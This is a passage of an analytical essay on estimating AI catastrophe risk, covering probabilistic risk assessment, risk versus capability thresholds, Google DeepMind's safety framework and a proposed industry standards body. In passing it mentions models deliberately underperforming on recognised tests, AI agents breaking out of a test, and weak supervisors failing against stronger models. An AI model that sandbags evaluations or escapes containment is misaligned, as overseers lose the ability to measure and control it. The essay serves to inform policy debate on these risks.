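The Shuttle went on to fly 135 times, and NASA lost two, or about one in 68. The engineers' guess of one in 100 was therefore quite good, although a retrospective analysis by NASA put the risk on the earliest flights at about one in ten. After *Challenger*, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck used it in 1990 to study the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat, and found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. They also warned about insulation falling off the fuel tank and hitting the tiles. In 2003 a piece of that insulation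 broke a hole in the edge of *Columbia*'s wing, and seven more people died. (It hit a panel beside the tiles, which their study didn't cover.)

In both industries, the analysis revealed real weaknesses, but the final figure misled people. Both industries could also test parts and count failures. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and nobody can yet list which parts would have to fail before people lost control of it. Carlsmith's six claims are about as close as anyone has come to a fault tree for AI, but the probabilities he assigns to them are all guesses.

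### When the argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why very small calculated risks deserve particular suspicion. They were interested in the safety arguments for particle accelerators, which some people feared could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If physicists calculate that the chance is one in a billion, that is the chance of disaster only if their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

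P(*X*) = P(*X*, given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*, given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The second term is then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is 100 times the calculated risk. Checking the one in a billion more carefully would be a waste of time. It would be much better to check the argument, or to find a second one that doesn't depend on the same assumptions.

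Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert.

The formula matters less for most p(doom) estimates, because they aren't small. Suppose someone's argument puts the risk at 10%, there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed could be anything from zero to 50%. The overall risk is then between 7% and 22%, a range that would surprise few people who quote 10%. The formula matters more for extreme estimates, including those near 100%, because a doubtful argument can't justify a nearly certain conclusion.

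It also limits how much a developer's argument that a model is safe can reassure anyone. Suppose the developer calculates a one in a million chance that the model will escape, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of escape if the argument is flawed. The risk is then about one in 1,000. A second, independent argument would help a great deal, but if the same team writes both, they may contain the same mistake, just as the same fire affected the pumps.

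If the argument is flawed, nobody can calculate the chance of disaster, because the argument was the method of calculation. The one in 10,000 above is a guess. The formula therefore can't give a reliable estimate to someone who has no idea what the risk is, but it can stop people from trusting a number just because it is very small.

### Proposals to use probabilities for AI

Some researchers still want AI companies to work with explicit probabilities, as aircraft makers do. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion hours of flight.

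In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider how a similar rule would work for AI. A risk threshold would directly state how much risk is too much. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold instead requires safeguards once a model can do a specific thing, such as give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon.

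Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to use risk thresholds directly. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then make most decisions by checking capabilities against those thresholds. They also think regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

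In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the work on the atomic bomb and had to consider whether the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Tegmark estimates that the constant is above 90% for the current race to build AGI.

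He and three of his students began the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They set weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones in four games and measured how often the supervisor succeeded. When the skill gap was large enough that the stronger player would normally win about ten out of eleven games of chess, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in the most favourable game and less than 14% of the time in the others. These results give good reason to worry about using weak models to supervise strong ones, but nobody knows how to convert the probability that a supervisor fails in a game into the probability of losing control of the world.

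The story of Compton's number also supports Tegmark less than it seems to. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, which is a strict risk threshold. However, the physicists' surviving report on the question, written in 1946, contains no probability. It compares the energy that a fire in the atmosphere would release with the energy it would lose, and finds that the losses are larger. The physicists had a margin of safety based on well-understood physics, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

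### Imagining disasters and pricing them

Nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster until someone has thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that this is an even bigger problem for AI than Knightian uncertainty. Knight's manufacturer could name the possible outcomes, whereas many of the ways AI could cause harm may not have occurred to anybody. Regulators of new medicines don't have this difficulty, because they know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often a drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the diagnoses and reporting systems that make such counting possible.

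Carpenter and colleagues want to borrow a method from terrorism insurance. The American government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, which it describes in detail. In one, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest.

For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do, and officials would use the combined results. The two groups would repeat this regularly, so that more disasters moved from the unimagined category to the imagined one. In the simplest version of the mathematics, if a type of disaster happens on average λ times a year and costs *Z* on average, the expected loss over *t* years is

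λ × *t* × *Z*.

Someone who relies only on past events sets λ to zero for everything that hasn't happened yet. A scenario gives the underwriters a reason to set it above zero.

Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is a good idea because people who have spent weeks on a story may start to believe it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm some fears, since a frightening but implausible story should look less likely once someone has to spell out the steps.

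But in the caesium exercise, insurers estimate only how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely it is. They can do that quite well because they know which buildings they cover. AI underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, with no more experience of AI disasters than anyone else. A scenario as detailed as that exact bomb on that exact corner has practically no chance of happening, so the underwriters would need to decide how many similar disasters each scenario stands for, and their answer could change the total by a factor of thousands.

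The scenarios could be useful even if nobody trusted the probabilities. A government that had read a detailed account of AI agents breaking out of a test would have known before the summer of 2026 to ask whether the test computers were connected to the internet.

### Capability thresholds at Google DeepMind

Hassabis's company uses capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them Critical Capability Levels. To set them, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and the ability to speed up AI research. Version 3.1, released in April, added lower "tracked" levels meant to catch significant risks earlier.

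Testers check how close a new model is to each level before its first release. They also set an alert threshold below the level, so that a model which improves between tests doesn't pass it unnoticed. What happens next depends on the result:

| Test result | What the company requires |
| --- | --- |
| No level reached | Nothing further, because it considers the risk acceptable |
| A critical level for misuse reached | Adequate security for the model, and safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable before outside release |
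| The critical level for AI research reached | The same, but also before high-risk use inside the company |

In the last two cases, staff also have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use.

The framework contains no figure for acceptable risk. Staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, and how frequent and serious related incidents have been. They then have to make what Google DeepMind (2025) called "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which Google admits will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

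Staff may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, a new model adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every company follows it, the total risk keeps growing even though each release adds little. Google acknowledges that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

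The approach depends on tests that show what a model can do. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly could score below a threshold that its real abilities exceed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

### Whether a threshold hides a probability

A company can apply a capability threshold without estimating any probabilities, but it is much harder to see how the company could choose the threshold without estimating them.

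Take help with biological weapons. Suppose *n* groups a year try to make one, each has a chance *s*₀ of succeeding without the model and *s*₁ with it, and a successful attack kills *D* people. The model then adds

*n* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *D*

expected deaths a year. A capability test can measure something like *s*₁ − *s*₀, by comparing how well people do with and without the model. But whether a given improvement is too much depends on *n* and *D*.

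Suppose the company won't accept more than 1,000 expected deaths a year, and that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. If ten groups try each year, it should act when the model raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If one group tries every ten years, the threshold rises to 10 percentage points. A company that sets the threshold at 1 percentage point is therefore implicitly assuming that about one group tries each year.

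The September 2025 version of Google's framework defined several of its levels by whether a model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and nobody can calculate expected harm without a probability. The current version also relies on a judgment of probability. It lets the company accept a model that has reached the tracked level for AI research and misalignment if staff consider it "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Volunteers who read "very unlikely" in sentences about climate change typically took it to mean a probability of about one in three.

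The rule for models that reach no level also contains a judgement. It treats the risk from them as acceptable because they shouldn't have the abilities needed for severe harm, but the company only looked at the main foreseeable routes to such harm. If there is a route that nobody foresaw, a model could follow it without setting off an alert. American nuclear regulators had the same problem when they prepared for a giant pipe break and the accident that happened involved a stuck valve.

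So a capability threshold still depends on an implicit probability judgement, but a much easier one than p(doom). The people who choose the threshold need only a rough idea of how many groups might attempt one kind of attack, and they can ask police and intelligence agencies for that. People who disagree completely about how likely AI is to end civilisation can still agree that a model which can guide a beginner through making a virus needs strong safeguards.

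The advantage is smaller for loss of control, where there are no known attackers to count and the risk depends on what the model would try to do as well as what it can do. The choice of threshold depends on almost the same questions as p(doom), namely how controllable the systems are and how quickly they will improve. A company can still set a cautious threshold without answering these questions, but it can't show that the threshold is cautious enough.

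Companies could make the hidden judgement visible by following Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's advice. If Google published the number of attacks and deaths it had in mind when it chose each level, outsiders could challenge those numbers. Hassabis would not have to give a p(doom), and the figures could be as rough as the evidence, which would answer his complaint about precision.

### Hassabis's standards body

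In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to take some of these decisions out of the companies' hands. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokers and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding, but Hassabis wanted independent members to have a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

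The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not it was open. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States.

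Hassabis wants the tests to cover dangerous abilities, such as those that could be used for cyberattacks or biological threats, and to look for signs that AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Testers would also check that a model's reasoning appears in words that people can read. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

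None of this requires a probability of catastrophe, so it fits Hassabis's refusal to give one. But it has two gaps. A review before release comes too late for a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it, as several did that summer. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say what would make it necessary. Test results could be the trigger, but somebody would have to decide which results were bad enough, and setting that threshold would also require a judgement about risk.

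Hassabis didn't wait for such a trigger before supporting a slowdown. He backed Amodei's 12 September call for slower AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 and that his talks with the Trump administration had been "very positive". That July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also said the industry and the administration might soon agree on something like FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order, but 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves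 first.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead with an AI safety body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's provisional name and says the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce these standards.

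They also hadn't decided whether the new body would test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre, which some planners thought had too few resources. They discussed possible scientific advisers, including Paul Christiano, whose 46% is one of the best-known p(doom) figures, though 李 notes that they had not yet approached everyone on their list.

On 29 September the White House announced a separate, voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which concentrates on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies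 would be "policing each other". The signatories include the two companies whose leaders had opposed the executive order, but the agreement didn't create the body Hassabis wanted.

The version the three companies planned lacks FINRA's legal authority. Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. Without government backing, a standards body can't stop a company from leaving when the standards become inconvenient. Its members also have an interest in where it sets the thresholds. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said that the real dispute is over who writes the rules.

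His complaint has more force because a capability threshold is more than a technical fact about a model. Whoever sets it decides how much risk the public should accept and which companies have to pay for safeguards. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, and to bring them in once their models passed a benchmark that the new body would choose.
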